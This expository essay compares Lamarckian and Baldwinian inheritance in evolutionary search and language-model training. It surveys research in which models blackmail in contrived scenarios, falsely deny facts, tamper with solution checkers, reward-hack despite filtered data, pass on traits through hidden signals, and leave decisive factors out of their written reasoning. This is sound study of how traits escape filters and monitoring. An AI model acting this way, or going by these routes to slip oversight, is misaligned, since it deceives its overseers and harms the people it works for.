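The algorithm keeps one string at a time. In each iteration it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability $1/n$, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. Suppose $n$ is 100 and the third block is 0000.

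- **Darwinian search** has to flip all four bits in one mutation, since anything less lowers the score. The chance is about one in 100 million.
- **Lamarckian search** needs only three of the four flips, because local search supplies the last one. This happens about once in 250,000 mutations. After one or two flips, local search turns the block back into 0000 and writes that into the string, so the progress is lost.
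- **Baldwinian search** gives 1000 the score that local search reaches from it, 11, which equals the parent's. The algorithm therefore keeps 1000 as it is. A later mutation can turn it into 1100 and another into 1110, from which local search completes the block. This random walk takes a few hundred mutations.

Benito and colleagues proved that the expected number of iterations grows as $n^{k+1}$ for Darwinian search, $n^k$ for Lamarckian and $n^2$ for Baldwinian. With $n=100$ and $k=4$, these terms equal 10 billion, 100 million and 10,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the ratios between these figures are only rough.

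They also leave out the evaluations used during local search, which can be numerous. A step that has to score all $n$ neighbours of a string uses $n$ evaluations. A Lamarckian parent is already a local optimum, so its offspring usually need only a few steps. A Baldwinian string accumulates blocks with one bit missing, which local search has to complete again each time the string is evaluated. The number of steps each time therefore grows in proportion to $n$, and the total number of evaluations grows as $n^4$. The table shows the resulting orders of magnitude for strings of about 100 bits.

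| Block length | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 1 million | 100 million |
| 3 | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| 4 | 10 billion | 10 billion | 100 million |
| 5 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 million |

Baldwinian search is the worst choice for the shallowest traps and the best for traps of length 4 or more. A local search that needed less computation would speed up the Lamarckian version by a factor of at most about $n$, which isn't enough to match Baldwinian search at length 5. The problem was built to contain traps, so these results don't show how common traps are in other problems.

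### Results on graph problems

Benito and colleagues also tried two standard problems about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The independent-set problem is to find the largest set of points with no two joined, and the maximum-cut problem is to split the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. Every algorithm had 40,000 evaluations per graph. The table gives average scores on some of the larger graphs, along with those of specialised solvers.

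| Problem and type of graph | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Baldwinian | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, Erdős–Rényi | 30.7 | 37.8 | 42.1 | 45.6 |
| Independent set, Barabási–Albert | 405.7 | 429.0 | 433.6 | 433.8 |
| Independent set, RB | 31.2 | 37.1 | 36.9 | 42.6 |
| Maximum cut, Erdős–Rényi | 23,549 | 23,862 | 23,857 | 23,884 |
| Maximum cut, RB | 31,623 | 32,001 | 32,001 | 33,914 |

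Baldwinian search generally did best on independent sets, while Lamarckian and Baldwinian search performed equally well on maximum cut. On nine of the large Erdős–Rényi graphs, an evolutionary algorithm found a bigger independent set than the specialised solver. Baldwinian search found six of these sets, and a hybrid that writes the improvement back only some of the time found the other three. The hybrid had no general advantage. It usually worked best when it wrote improvements back 15% of the time on independent sets and 90% of the time on maximum cut, so it mostly behaved like whichever pure method suited the problem.

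The "local search" for independent sets was only a repair step that removed points until no two were joined, and it never added any. The Lamarckian method writes the result back, which permanently deletes points that might have fitted into a better set later. This probably accounts for some of its disadvantage. Comparing the methods by number of evaluations also favours the Baldwinian method, because each of its evaluations took longer. On the large RB graphs, an independent-set run took 19.7 seconds with the Baldwinian method and 3.4 seconds with the Lamarckian method.

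### Changing environments

The value of an inherited solution also depends on whether it still works in the next generation. Thomsen and Rasmussen simulated agents made of bits. The more of an agent's bits match the environment, the faster it gathers resources, and it divides in two once it has gathered enough. Darwinian agents change only by mutation when they divide. Lamarckian and Baldwinian agents can also learn, by flipping a random bit and flipping it back if they start gathering more slowly. Each attempt uses some resources. Apart from mutations, a Lamarckian daughter receives its parent's current bits, and a Baldwinian daughter receives the bits its parent started with.

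In a constant environment, the Lamarckian population improved fastest. The Baldwinian population's inborn bits improved even more slowly than the Darwinian population's, because its members used resources for learning that they would otherwise have used to divide.

Thomsen and Rasmussen then scrambled the environment every 100 steps, about as long as the agents took to reproduce. They averaged the share of matching bits over 20 runs.

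| Kind of agent | Match after learning | Inborn match |
|---|---|---|
| Lamarckian | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Baldwinian | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Darwinian | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A random string would score 0.50, so mutation and selection achieved almost nothing before the next change. The Baldwinian agents did better only because each one learned anew.

When the three kinds of agent differed only in how they inherit, increasing the resources needed for learning made little difference until the amount became extreme. In a constant environment, the Lamarckian population lost its lead when a learning attempt used 9 units and dividing required 10. The ranking changed more easily when the agents competed for space and the more complex kinds needed more resources to divide. When each level of complexity raised that requirement by 20% or more, Darwinian and Baldwinian agents won in the most rapidly changing environments.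 Lamarckian agents still did well where each change was small.

In other experiments, Lamarckian inheritance did worse in changing environments even without any such handicap. Thomsen and Rasmussen cite a 1999 simulation by Sasaki and Tokoro, in which neural networks had to tell food from poison while the materials kept changing. The population that inherited nothing its parents had learned adapted best. Results were similar for the simulated cheetah that had to alternate between running forwards and backwards. The difference probably depends on how much of the parent's knowledge remains true. A daughter in Thomsen and Rasmussen's simulation often lived in her mother's environment for a while, whereas the cheetah had to reverse direction in the next episode.

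This suggests training methods that stay useful into a model's weights and leaving temporary facts in the context. A model that has memorised this week's prices has to unlearn them when prices change.

### When learning slows selection

In Baldwinian inheritance, the inborn part of a behaviour improves only through selection between genotypes. Learning can speed this up or slow it down, even if it costs nothing. Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2009), in *The Influence of Learning on Evolution*, give a rule for telling which will happen. Let $f(x)$ be the fitness of genotype $x$ without learning, and $f_l(x)$ its fitness with learning. Their *gain function* is

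$$g(x) = \frac{f_l(x)}{f(x)}$$

Learning speeds up evolution if $g$ rises towards the better genotypes, slows it down if $g$ falls, and makes no difference if $g$ is flat. This is because parents reproduce in proportion to their fitness, so only the ratios between their fitnesses matter.

Suppose a population has one animal with genotype 1 and one with genotype 2, and higher is better. The average genotype is 1.5. The last column shows the expected average after one round of selection.

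| Effect of learning | Fitness of genotype 1 | Fitness of genotype 2 | New average genotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Doubles both | 2 | 4 | 1.67 |
| Adds 1 to both | 2 | 3 | 1.60 |
| Helps only the better genotype | 1 | 4 | 1.80 |

Adding 1 to both makes every animal fitter, yet the genotype improves more slowly because the weaker animal has gained proportionally more.

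Paenke and colleagues apply the rule to a model by the biologist Papaj, in which insects must adapt to a new host plant. An insect's inborn response $x$ lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and learning closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap in each trial. With typical settings, the average response over a lifetime of 100 trials is about $1 - 0.166(1-x)$. Fitness is 1 minus the square of the distance from the ideal.

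Without learning, an insect born at 0.2 has a fitness of 0.36 and one born at 0.8 has a fitness of 0.96, 2.7 times as high. With learning, their fitnesses are 0.982 and 0.999. The second insect's advantage is now less than 2%, so selection barely favours it, which is the hiding effect mentioned earlier.

In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation the gain function slopes the other way, because learning created the differences in fitness between imperfect genotypes.

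The rule holds only while the population is climbing a single slope, not when it has to cross a fitness valley. Paenke and colleagues cite a model by Borenstein and colleagues in which learning makes the valleys shallower and evolution crosses them sooner on average. Learning can therefore slow evolution on a single slope but still help a population escape a local optimum, which fits the results of Benito and colleagues.

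Mayley (1996), in *No Pain, No Gain*, puts the cost of learning into a formula. Suppose an animal with inborn behaviour $I$ learns a better behaviour $J$. Its fitness is

$$F = f(J) - C(I,J)$$

where $C(I,J)$ is the cost of getting from one to the other. If two animals both reach a behaviour worth 10 points, at costs of 3 and 1, their fitnesses are 7 and 9, and selection favours the one with less to learn. If learning is free, both have a fitness of 10 and selection can't tell them apart.

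How much the time and mistakes involved in learning reduce fitness depends on when fitness is measured. Mayley contrasts continual assessment, where a slow learner loses points throughout its life, with "posthumous" assessment, where only the final performance counts. Training that rewards a language model's final answer, however long the reasoning, is posthumous in this sense.

A further condition, which Mayley calls *neighbourhood correlation*, is that similar behaviours must come from similar genotypes. Otherwise, an animal that needs to learn only a little may have very different genes from one born with the full behaviour. Similarly, a model that reasons its way to an answer may have very different weights from one that gives the same answer at once.

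### Hidden differences between models

Hiding is a practical problem for any method that compares versions of a model by score. Suppose one version answers 40% of questions correctly without reasoning and another 60%, but with reasoning they reach 95% and 96%. Testing both with reasoning would barely show that the second is clearly better at answering immediately. Such a test would need about 70 times as many questions as one without reasoning to distinguish the two versions with the same statistical confidence.

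Evolution strategies rescale the scores in each round, so a one-point gap can still produce a full-sized update, but rescaling also magnifies the noise. If the goal is to improve immediate answers, testing them directly or lowering the score for longer reasoning would work better.

Copying avoids much of this problem because it doesn't depend on a difference in score between versions of the weights. Training a model to give the answer without the reasoning produces a gradient that shows which weights to change, even when every version would eventually get the answer right. The Lamarckian method is clearly faster here, once the model has found a right answer to copy.

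### How copying can narrow a model's solutions

Lamarckian search got stuck because it kept replacing different strings with the same local optimum. In the graph experiments, too, Baldwinian populations stayed more varied, with two members differing in more bits on average than in Lamarckian populations. On the large Barabási–Albert graphs, Baldwinian search found an average of about 6,055 different versions of its best independent set, compared with 330 for Lamarckian search.

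On maximum cut, Lamarckian search instead had the higher count for the same type of graph, at about 27,500 compared with 2,250 for Baldwinian search. A population whose members are all alike can still find many slightly different solutions in one small region. Greater variety also didn't guarantee better results, since the Darwinian populations were more varied than the Lamarckian ones but scored lower.

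A language model's policy can narrow even when all its successful methods earn the same reward. In the earlier example, the model solves a problem by method A 15% of the time, by method B 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. Training it on a large fixed batch of its own successes keeps the ratio of A to B at three to one.

The result is different if the program takes one small step, collects new samples from the updated model, and repeats. For reward-only training applied directly to the logits, the expected step for a method with probability $\pi_i$ and reward $R_i$ is

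$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,\pi_i\,(R_i - p)$$

where $p$ is the overall success rate. Both methods earn a reward of 1, but A's logit rises three times as fast because the model uses A three times as often. That makes A more common still. If all failures count as a single option, then by the time the success rate reaches 99%, the model uses A 96.5% of the time and B 2.5%. The ratio has grown from 3 to about 38, although B works just as well.

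Narrowing of this kind makes the first attempt better and later attempts less useful. Suppose three quarters of new problems can be solved only by method A and one quarter only by method B. The table compares a model that has kept both methods with one that has nearly lost B.

| Share of attempts using A and B | Solved at the first attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 62.5% | 99.7% |
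| 97.5% and 2.5% | 73.8% | 83.3% |

Chance adds to the effect when batches are small. If method B accounts for 5% of successes and a batch contains 20 successes, there is a 36% chance that none of them uses B, in which case B gets no reinforcement in that round. Similarly, Harvey found that useful alleles disappeared from the population by chance in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation.

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 partly support this. In the Limit-of-RLVR results, first attempts likewise improved, but the range of solved problems did not widen. The comparison by Ba and colleagues is closer to a test of the two kinds of inheritance. In it, GRPO did better on first attempts, while evolution strategies did better over many attempts.

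Success over many attempts is an indirect measure of variety, however. A model could find the same range of answers by fewer methods, or lose some answers because training damaged its abilities more generally. There is also evidence that copying does not always narrow a model. The model that Shenfeld and colleagues trained on new skills kept its lead when allowed many attempts, perhaps because its teacher's demonstrations included successes that it rarely or never produced alone. Narrowing seems most likely when a model trains repeatedly on its own most common successes, and less likely when the training material keeps introducing something new. Expert iteration is also partly protected if the search explores unlikely moves and the network copies the search's whole distribution of moves.

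### Pope's argument about lost learning

Some writers have used the speed of human evolution to predict the speed of AI progress. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards. In 2022 the AI researcher Nate Soares described a possible "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly start to generalise widely and its alignment with human aims fails to keep up. Human evolution was the central analogy. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replies that the human rise had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share. The argument concerns inheritance, and runs as follows:

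1. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned is lost when it dies. Only genes get through to the next generation.
2. Learning is vastly faster than genetic evolution, so this loss is enormous.
3. Human culture began to preserve part of what each generation learned. That removed much of the loss and caused the sudden rise, though brains themselves had improved gradually.
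4. AI training does not throw away learning on that scale, so there is no similar loss to remove.
5. The human rise is therefore no evidence that AI will make a similar leap.

Pope supports the second and third premises with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if culture saves one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. Pope thinks this assumption is conservative but doesn't measure it.

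On the fourth premise, Pope points out that developers put most of their computation into training one large model, rather than running billions of steps of learning, deleting the result, and making one small adjustment to the starting point. Some methods do have an inner and an outer loop. In one of these, MAML, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, far less than a billion times as much, and later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner loop.

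Developers often train new models from scratch, which discards the work done in training earlier ones. The loss is relatively small because each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the latest. Recovering that work would be useful, but the gain would be far smaller than the one that came with the arrival of culture.

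*Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* notes that Pope's argument depends on culture explaining the entire human leap in capabilities. If something else contributed, ruling out a cultural leap in AI would not rule out a leap from that other cause.

### Was the human channel new?

Critics of the first premise point out that inheritance outside the genes is old and common. Many animals imitate their parents, hormones in the womb affect development, and young beavers can inherit a dam. Passing on useful knowledge is such an obvious advantage that it would be strange if evolution had barely used it before humans appeared.

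Pope answers that those channels already carried as much as they could. A lion can teach her cubs to hunt, and the cubs can teach theirs, but each generation passes on about the same amount. Suppose genes add one unit of useful information per generation and parental teaching adds a fixed 50. After 1,000 generations, the animals have 1,050 units instead of the 1,000 they would have from genes alone. In human culture, each generation adds to everything it received. If it added 50 new units each time, the total would be 51,000.

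This answers the arithmetical part of the objection, but it raises the question of why human culture could keep growing when other animals' traditions could not. Possible causes include language and larger groups. If the cause was a discovery that suddenly made existing channels far more useful, the human case would be an example of the kind of surprise that Pope thinks it gives no reason to expect. Nobody knows enough about early humans to settle this, and Pope's conclusion depends on having identified the mechanism correctly.

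*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review by Steven Byrnes, argues that culture became powerful not only because people transmit ideas, but also because they select the ones that make sense and build on them. If people passed on every idea equally well, culture would fill up with nonsense. By this account, AI systems could already match humans at transmitting ideas and still make a leap in capability once they can judge and accumulate ideas without human help.

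### Could AI open a new channel of its own?

Pope accepts that AI progress could accelerate rapidly if AI systems do AI research or seek out new training data. The second resembles human culture because one generation's output becomes the next one's training material. Pope expects a smaller jump in either case, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before.

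The obvious candidate for a new channel is learning that continues without people supplying the material. Mathematicians who spent a month shut in a building together would come out knowing more mathematics, but what a language model works out in one context can be unavailable to it in the next. Some argue that progress might jump if someone found a stable way to keep everything a model works out.

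Pope answers that such learning requires a model to be better at judging its outputs than at producing them. In chess the rules determine who won, and in formal mathematics a program can check every step. Most subjects have no such check. A model that trains on outputs it rates as good will improve for a while, until its ratings no longer match real quality. On this view, this kind of learning becomes possible one subject at a time, and only as far as the available checking allows.

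Byrnes thinks this underrates judgement. Mathematicians made progress for centuries without proof-checking software, and their sense of which ideas were promising improved as they worked. An AI whose judgement improved the same way would not have to wait for a perfect checker in each subject. Byrnes also notes that an AI with better judgement learns more from each experiment, so the amount of new data it has could seriously understate its progress.

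### Training on reasoning as a channel

Training a model on its own reasoning bears on this dispute because it preserves some of what the model worked out in a context, which would otherwise be lost. This could be a late AI equivalent of culture. Some readers of Pope's essay have suggested that long chains of thought now recreate the conditions of evolution, because the model does a great deal of reasoning for each update to its weights.

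The amount of inner work can be large. If a training step uses 500 questions with 30 attempts each, and each attempt is 10,000 tokens long, the model writes 150 million tokens for one update. But those tokens are split across 15,000 separate attempts, and none can build on another. The longest continuous piece of work is 10,000 tokens, while Pope's human generation has 1.2 billion brain updates, about 120,000 times as many, so there is much less accumulated learning to lose in one context.

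The update also uses the text of the attempts, whereas natural selection has no access to what an animal learned. Unlike a newborn animal, the model starts each context with what earlier training put in its weights. So the channel has existed for as long as developers have trained models this way. AlphaGo Zero used such a channel in 2017 and STaR did in 2022, both before Pope's essay.

That supports the fourth premise, though it doesn't show that opening a channel has gradual effects. AlphaGo Zero improved enormously in three days of training, while STaR's gains were modest by comparison. The two systems differed in how far search could improve on what the network already did, and in how reliably the result could be judged. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, where proof checkers can reliably verify the result.

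Some of the loss that Pope describes remains, because most of what a model works out during use disappears with the context. This loss grows as models work for longer on each task. Developers can recover the reasoning by training on the records, but they need a way to choose which results to keep. A better way of choosing could make a large stock of discarded reasoning useful all at once. The size of the resulting jump would depend on how much of that stock contains anything not already in the weights, which nobody has measured.

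## How predictable the inherited dispositions are

Developers who train a model on its stored reasoning can at least read that reasoning first, an advantage that animal breeders lack. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, selecting them only for tameness. Within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues cite these foxes because training, too, can bring along traits that nobody selected for. Belyaev could not have read about the ears in the foxes' genes. With text, the prospects look better:

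1. Whatever training will write into the weights exists beforehand as text.
2. People can read this text, or have another model read it, and recognise any unwanted tendency.
3. If they delete or rewrite the passages that show the tendency, the model won't inherit it.

This argument applies only to training that copies text. In evolution strategies, a model's answers affect the update only through their scores, so reading them reveals little about what the weights will inherit. Even when training copies text, the update also depends on the current weights, which nobody can read the way they read text.

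A developer may want to predict whether the model will acquire the intended behaviour, what else it will acquire, and how long the effects will last. The first is by far the easiest to predict.

### Acquiring the intended behaviour

Gains in reasoning follow a surprisingly simple pattern. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, examined how reinforcement learning changes a model's weight matrices. Most of the useful change had the form

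$$\Delta W \approx \sigma\,u\,v^{\top}$$

where $u$ is a column of numbers, $v^{\top}$ is a row and $\sigma$ is the size of the change. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but this form needs only about 8,200 numbers. It recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. It also developed almost linearly during training, so early updates gave a good indication of later ones. These results concern test scores, however, and two models with the same score can have different dispositions.

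Developers can still misjudge what their training material teaches. The model that Saka trained on a rule could recite it but not apply it. A model may also learn something that matches the intended behaviour only during training. If an agent always finds its reward behind a green door on the left, it may learn to look for green doors or to turn left, and nobody can tell which until the agent is tested with the green door on the right. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents through more than 100 different sequences of tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, because there was no principled way to predict an agent's goals in a new setting from its training history.

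A few bad examples can teach a model to cheat. Wang (2026) introduced Countdown-Code, an environment in which a model can either solve an arithmetic puzzle or tamper with the program that checks the solution. Models learned to tamper even when only a small fraction of the fine-tuning examples contained tampering. Filtering ought to solve this kind of problem, because a program can detect tampering in the text.

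### Traits that survive filtering

Filtering often works much less well than this suggests. Josh Engels, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied the problem in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026). SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning on written answers. They use the term "hereditary traits" for quirks of Google's Gemini models that other models lack, and examined three of them:

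- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that the year is really 2026 when it summarises documents from that year.
- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when someone repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. This test comes from *Gemma Needs Help*, which scores distress from 0 to 10. By the eighth turn, over 70% of conversations with one of Google's Gemma models scored at least 5, compared with under 1% for models from other companies.
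- **Blackmail.** In a contrived scenario, the model learns of an affair from emails and can use it as leverage.

The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 questions several times, changing only the source of the answers. The model showed date confusion and blackmail when the answers came from another Gemini model, but not when they came from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without these traits. Since the questions and starting weights were the same, the answers must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, hardly depended on the source of the answers, but it fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual training questions.

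The team then looked for the answers responsible. About 7% of the questions had answers that mentioned a date, and about 5% had answers that involved role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date questions with Olmo's removed the date confusion, and doing the same for the role-play questions removed the blackmail. Deleting those questions instead had almost no effect.

An open replication in July 2026 found the same pattern in models that anyone can download. In the blackmail experiment, the teacher was a Gemma model that blackmailed almost every time, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super. After training on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general questions, the student blackmailed in 116 of 450 trials. A second experiment tested false denials of documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. The teacher was a Qwen model that denied about 44% of these facts, and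 the student was a small Llama model.

| Trait in the student | Before training | Teacher's answers | Related questions deleted | Another model's answers to related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 4.7% | 25.8% | 26.2% | 8.7% |
| False denials about China | about 1% | over 30% | about 35% | about 5% |

For blackmail, the related questions were the 844 that involved role-play. In the China experiment, a classifier found only 4 sensitive answers among the 20,000, so there was almost nothing to delete. The last figure in the China row comes from adding 660 new questions about China, with honest answers from another model. When the Qwen teacher answered those 660 questions instead, false denials rose to 48%.

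### Why rewriting works better than deleting

A small invented example shows how deletion can fail. Suppose the strength of some tendency is $w_1$ on ordinary questions and $w_1 + w_2$ in role-play, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights that both start at 0. The teacher shows the tendency at strength 2 in both settings.

| Training data | $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Tendency in role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the teacher's answers | 2 | 0 | 2 |
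| Role-play questions deleted | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Role-play answers rewritten to strength −2 | 2 | −4 | −2 |

After deletion, the model still learns the tendency from the ordinary answers, and it has no training examples that show it how to behave differently in role-play. Rewriting adds such examples.

The example assumes that ordinary answers carry the tendency in some form, but researchers have not established what form. Mild versions of the trait may escape the filter. The replication tested this by training a Qwen base model on Gemma's answers after removing any with even slight negative emotion. One pass of the filter removed 1,011 of the 20,000 answers and left the student with an average distress score of 0.68. Combining three passes removed nearly twice as many answers, but the score fell only to 0.63, a drop within the variation between runs. The student's distress was also much milder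 than its teacher's.

Alternatively, the student may infer from the answers what kind of character it is supposed to be, and fill in the rest of that character. In a simple version of this idea, the student comes to believe it is Gemma. The replication removed every answer that mentioned Google or its models, after which the student no longer identified itself as Gemma but expressed just as much distress. Google DeepMind also doubts that a single "Gemini-ness" underlies all three traits, because the traits responded differently to the same changes. For blackmail, the team suspects that the student inherits a readiness to role-play, which leads to blackmail in a scenario that invites it. Someone screening the data for threats would have had no obvious reason to remove role-play.

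Traits do not always transfer. After training on Gemma's answers, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen base model blackmailed in at most 1% of trials, although it did engage with the scenario. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached at most 3%, about the same as before training, but this is weak evidence because nearly half of its responses in one version of the test degenerated into gibberish. Small models can inherit other traits. A Llama model of the same size picked up the false denials about China. A developer who tests for one trait in one small model could therefore easily and wrongly conclude that the data are safe.

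### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic reported a more extreme case in 2025, which they called *subliminal learning*. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers also came to prefer owls. Nature Asia reports that in the later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. A teacher that behaved harmfully also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with negative associations.

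The student may inherit something cruder than a preference. In the discussion of *Subliminal Learning*, a reader who repeated the owl experiment found that the student also named the owl somewhat more often as its *least* favourite animal. Part of the effect may be that training made the word "owl" more likely whenever someone asks about animals.

The original work found the effect only when teacher and student shared the same base model. The matrix $J$ introduced earlier, which records how each weight affects each output, suggests why. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared base by a small change $\Delta\theta_T$. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about $J\,\Delta\theta_T$. If the student takes a small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its own change is

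$$\Delta\theta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta_T$$

To see whether the student has moved towards the teacher, multiply the two changes together:

$$\Delta\theta_T \cdot \Delta\theta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\,\Delta\theta_T\rVert^2 \geq 0$$

This is never negative, whether the input concerns owls or numbers, so matching the teacher on any subject moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, or at worst leaves them no further away. The argument no longer holds for a student with a different base, because its $J$ is different. The argument also applies less directly to a teacher that got its preference from a prompt. A prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so the argument holds only if the prompt acts like a small change to them.

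Subliminal learning is therefore unlikely to explain the blackmail and China results, where teacher and student came from different model families. It matters more for a model that trains on its own outputs, because teacher and student then always share a base model. If a prompt or an earlier stage of training gave the teacher an unwanted trait, harmless-looking outputs could pass it on to the student.

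Some research has also reported hidden transfer between unrelated models, in which a preference for some target survived a filter that removed references to it. Critics suspect that the filter missed associations, since answers that never mention London can still mention rain and fish and chips.

### Right answers with unwanted reasoning

Developers often filter by checking final answers, which can miss a tendency that shows only in the reasoning. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the tests was wrong. A model can cheat by writing code that returns the wrong answer for that test alone. The experiment had three steps:

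1. The model attempted each problem ten times, with an instruction that encouraged cheating.
2. The researchers kept only solutions that did not cheat.
3. They trained the model on these solutions, including the reasoning, without the instruction.

This is a form of context distillation, except that Azarbal and colleagues had removed every example in which the instruction had its intended effect. They found that the model nevertheless cheated more often after training, even on the same kind of problems it was trained on.

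The training set had only 146 solutions, so the researchers could check many by hand, and they removed two or three cheats that an automatic judge had missed. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned a test, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Reading the reasoning would therefore have given some warning that grading the answers did not, though not a very clear one, since seven of ten randomly chosen examples looked innocent.

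The same data affected other models differently. GPT-4o cheated more after training on them, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less. This is probably because the examples teach a model both to think about cheating and to decide against it. A model that rarely thinks about cheating mainly learns to consider it, while one that already cheats mainly learns to refrain. If so, nobody can predict from the text alone whether a model will cheat more or less after training on it.

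Readers disputed how much the experiment shows about the cause. It did not include a model trained on the answers without the reasoning, a comparison that would show whether the reasoning passed on the tendency. Some also questioned whether the problems that the model solved honestly despite the instruction were typical, although the ten attempts at each problem reduce this concern.

Views also differ on what training reinforces. One view is that it strengthens the internal computation that led the model to its answer, so *why* a model did the right thing matters as much as what it did. The objection is that a gradient step makes the same words more probable by whatever change to the weights is easiest, which may involve a different computation from the one that first produced them. The experiment supports the weaker claim that a model learns to repeat a kind of reasoning, but it doesn't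 show that the same computation still produces that reasoning.

The effect can also be useful. In later work, Azarbal and others had a model answer under instructions that discouraged misbehaviour, then trained the model to give the same answers under instructions that tolerated it. They wanted the model to behave well even in situations that would normally permit misbehaviour.

### Vestigial reasoning

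Reading the reasoning helps only if it reflects how the model reaches its answers. Some steps in a chain of thought are *vestigial*. The model keeps writing them because they once accompanied success, although they no longer affect the answer.

In one experiment, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications by a rule nobody had told it, such as approving all Canadians. After training, it sometimes mentioned the applicant's nationality and then made the right decision, as if it had reasoned its way there. But when the experimenters made it answer immediately, it mostly gave the same answers.

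Suppose that early in training, the model mentions nationality in 10% of its attempts. It succeeds in 90% of those attempts and 50% of the others. About 17% of the successes then mention nationality, so training only on successes spreads the habit. Later, the model learns to recognise nationality without writing it down, and succeeds 95% of the time whether or not it mentions it. Successes now mention nationality as often as attempts overall, so training neither strengthens nor removes the habit. How common the habit remains depends largely on how far it had spread before it stopped helping.

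Training can also remove important information from a model's written reasoning. Suppose the hidden rule is to approve only applicants whose net income is *below* zero. A model that mentions income will usually favour high earners and get the decision wrong. It succeeds more often when it discusses something else, so training makes mentions of income rarer. The model can also learn to follow the income rule without writing it down. A person reading its reasoning would then see other factors discussed but no mention of income, which decides the outcome.

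A length penalty would remove some vestigial steps. It might also teach the model to pack more meaning into fewer words, which could make the remaining reasoning harder to read. Without a penalty, the old steps preserve some evidence of how the model once solved the problem. They also pass to any model that trains on the text, because fine-tuning reinforces every step, whether or not it is useful.

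### Forecasting traits before training

Besides reading, researchers can predict what a model will inherit by measuring which traits tend to accompany reward. In Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, models learned to follow users' suggestions when at least half of those in training were right, but not when only 25% or 10% were. With four options per question, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time carries no information. Someone who knew only how accurate the suggestions were could have guessed which models would become too trusting.

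Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 features of a model's internal activity during 20 updates on school mathematics problems. Generally, features that initially accompanied correct answers grew stronger and those that accompanied wrong answers grew weaker. Most of this change happened within the first three to five updates, but the model's accuracy kept improving afterward. A feature's initial correlation with correct answers predicted the direction of its change but not the size.

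They use the Price equation to account for these changes and stress that it does not forecast them. The equation requires the factor by which training multiplied the probability of each output, which is known only after the update. A forecast needs an additional assumption about how the policy will change.

*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) makes such an assumption. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second network, the reward model, scores answers roughly as people would. The method measures the "price" of a feature, such as bold type, by deleting it from answers, leaving everything else alone, and recording how far the score falls. For a small update, the expected change in how often the model uses feature $f_k$ is

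$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f_k] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_k, r)$$

where $r$ is the reward. If features vary independently and their prices simply add up, the covariance is the price multiplied by the feature's variance. Suppose the number of bold phrases has a variance of 4. At a price of 0.3, the covariance is 1.2. If developers edit the reward model so that the price drops to 0.1, the covariance drops to 0.4, and bold type should spread a third as fast.

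Real features can break both conditions. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so a higher reward for formatting may also make answers longer. A thirteenth bold phrase probably adds less to the score than the first. The method is also local, since it starts from a partly trained model and predicts only the next few hundred steps.

In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, December 2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training procedures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

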